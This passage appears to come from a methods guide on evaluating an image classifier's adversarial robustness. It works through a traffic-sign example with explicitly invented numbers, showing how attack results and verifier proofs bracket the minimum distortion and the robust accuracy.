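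7. Report the proved bound and the smallest successful change together, along with accuracy on unaltered images and the settings of the attacks. The estimate doesn't belong in this bracket, because it proves nothing.

This example applies the procedure to one image, using invented numbers. The system shrinks a photograph of a traffic sign by averaging blocks of pixels, then runs a network on the result. The builder wants the system to resist every ℓ∞ change up to 4/255 by an attacker who knows the whole system. Sizes in the table are in units of 1/255.

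| Step | Result | Minimum distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard attack | Nothing at 8, success at 12 | at most 12 |
| Planted example | The attack misses it | at most 12 |
| Attack with another loss | Finds the planted example, then succeeds on the real system at 6 | at most 6 |
| Verifier, with the averaging step included | Proof at 2, no answer at 3 | above 2, at most 6 |
| Estimated lower bound | 3, only half the attack's distance | above 2, at most 6 |
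| Longer attack with more starting points | Success at 5 | above 2, at most 5 |

The system fails at 5/255, though after the standard attack the builder might have reported that it resisted changes of up to 8/255. The required budget of 4/255 lies between the final lower and upper bounds, so this image has been neither proved safe nor broken at that budget. Huang and colleagues use the term "anytime approximate guarantee" for a pair of bounds like this that can keep improving until they meet. A longer attack might lower the upper bound to 4/255 or below, and a longer verifier run might raise the lower bound to 4/255.

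For a whole test set, the builder counts the images in each group at the required budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system misclassifies 10 of 100 images without an attack, the attack succeeds on 25 more within 4/255, and the verifier proves 40 safe. That leaves 25 undecided, so the robust accuracy at 4/255 is between 40% and 65%. Repeating the count at other budgets gives two curves, one from the proofs and one from the attacks, with the true curve between them.
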